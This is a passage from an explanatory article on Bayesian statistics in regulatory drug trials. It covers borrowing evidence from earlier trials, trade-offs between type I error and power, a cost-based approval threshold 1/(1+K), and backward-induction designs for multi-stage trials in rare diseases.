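Critics object that strict control of the type I error rate discards information from earlier trials. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* notes that such control typically eliminates the gain in power, as in the blood pressure example, and proposes that regulators relax the limit according to their confidence in the prior. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) cites Grieve's argument that a small increase in the type I error rate should not rule out Bayesian methods. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports a more basic objection from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues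 that people deciding about a drug need the probability that it works, and that tying this probability to long-run error rates only causes confusion.

A strict limit also gives no weight to patients who miss an effective treatment. In the blood pressure example, borrowing at full weight adds 6.5 percentage points to the type I error rate and 22 points to the power. If the drug has an even chance of working, borrowing has the higher average utility as long as a false approval is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a missed treatment. This threshold rises to 13 if the chance is 80%, while at 20% borrowing is worthwhile only if a false approval does less harm than a missed treatment.

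Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the earlier evidence. The argument for relaxing the limit is strong for a second trial of the same drug in similar patients, if all earlier results are disclosed. It is much weaker if the company chose which studies to include. The draft guidance asks companies to list the sources they left out and explain why.

### A trial designed around its costs

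Sokolova and colleagues describe a design, based on work by Inoue and others in 2005, that puts the costs first. A correct decision costs nothing, missing an effective drug costs 1 and approving an ineffective one costs K. The best rule is to approve the drug when the posterior probability that it is ineffective is below

1/(1 + K)

The usual requirement of 97.5% corresponds to K = 39. For a serious disease without other treatments, a regulator might choose K = 9, which lowers the requirement to 90%. In the blood pressure trial with a flat prior, the type I error rate would then be 10% and the power 80%. Borrowing from the earlier trial gave almost the same rates, 9.0% and 78%. The two rules approve nearly the same drugs, but borrowing relies on the earlier evidence, while the lower requirement is justified by the need for a treatment.

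The utilities can also determine the size of the trial. Suppose the drug either does nothing or has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, with equal probability, and K is 1. The designer chooses the smallest sample for which the probability of a correct decision reaches a target. With a target of 92.8%, a trial comparing one group with a known standard needs 857 patients. The conventional formula gives the same number for a 5% type I error rate and 90% power. If the effect is 0.2 standard deviations instead, both methods give 214.

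Sokolova and colleagues take this as a sign that the two approaches are versions of the same calculation. The sample sizes do agree, but the decisions differ. With K = 1, the Bayesian rule makes each kind of error 7.2% of the time, while the conventional trial has rates of 5% and 10%. The conventional cut-off would be best for K = 1.7. For a drug trial with the usual 2.5% and 90%, the matching value is about 3. (It is so much lower than 39 because the choice is now between no effect and one specific benefit, and a z of 1.96 favours the benefit by only 3 to 1.)

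In a trial with several stages, the calculation can include a penalty per stage for the patients enrolled. Backward induction starts with the last possible stage and finds the best decision for every possible number of recoveries in each group. It then moves back one stage at a time and compares the value of stopping with the expected value of continuing, minus the penalty for the next stage. In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, this reduced the average size of a trial to between 14 and 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs, but power was also substantially lower. A lower penalty per stage makes the trial longer and more powerful. Sokolova and colleagues consider the method most suitable for rare diseases and for children, where sparing patients matters most.
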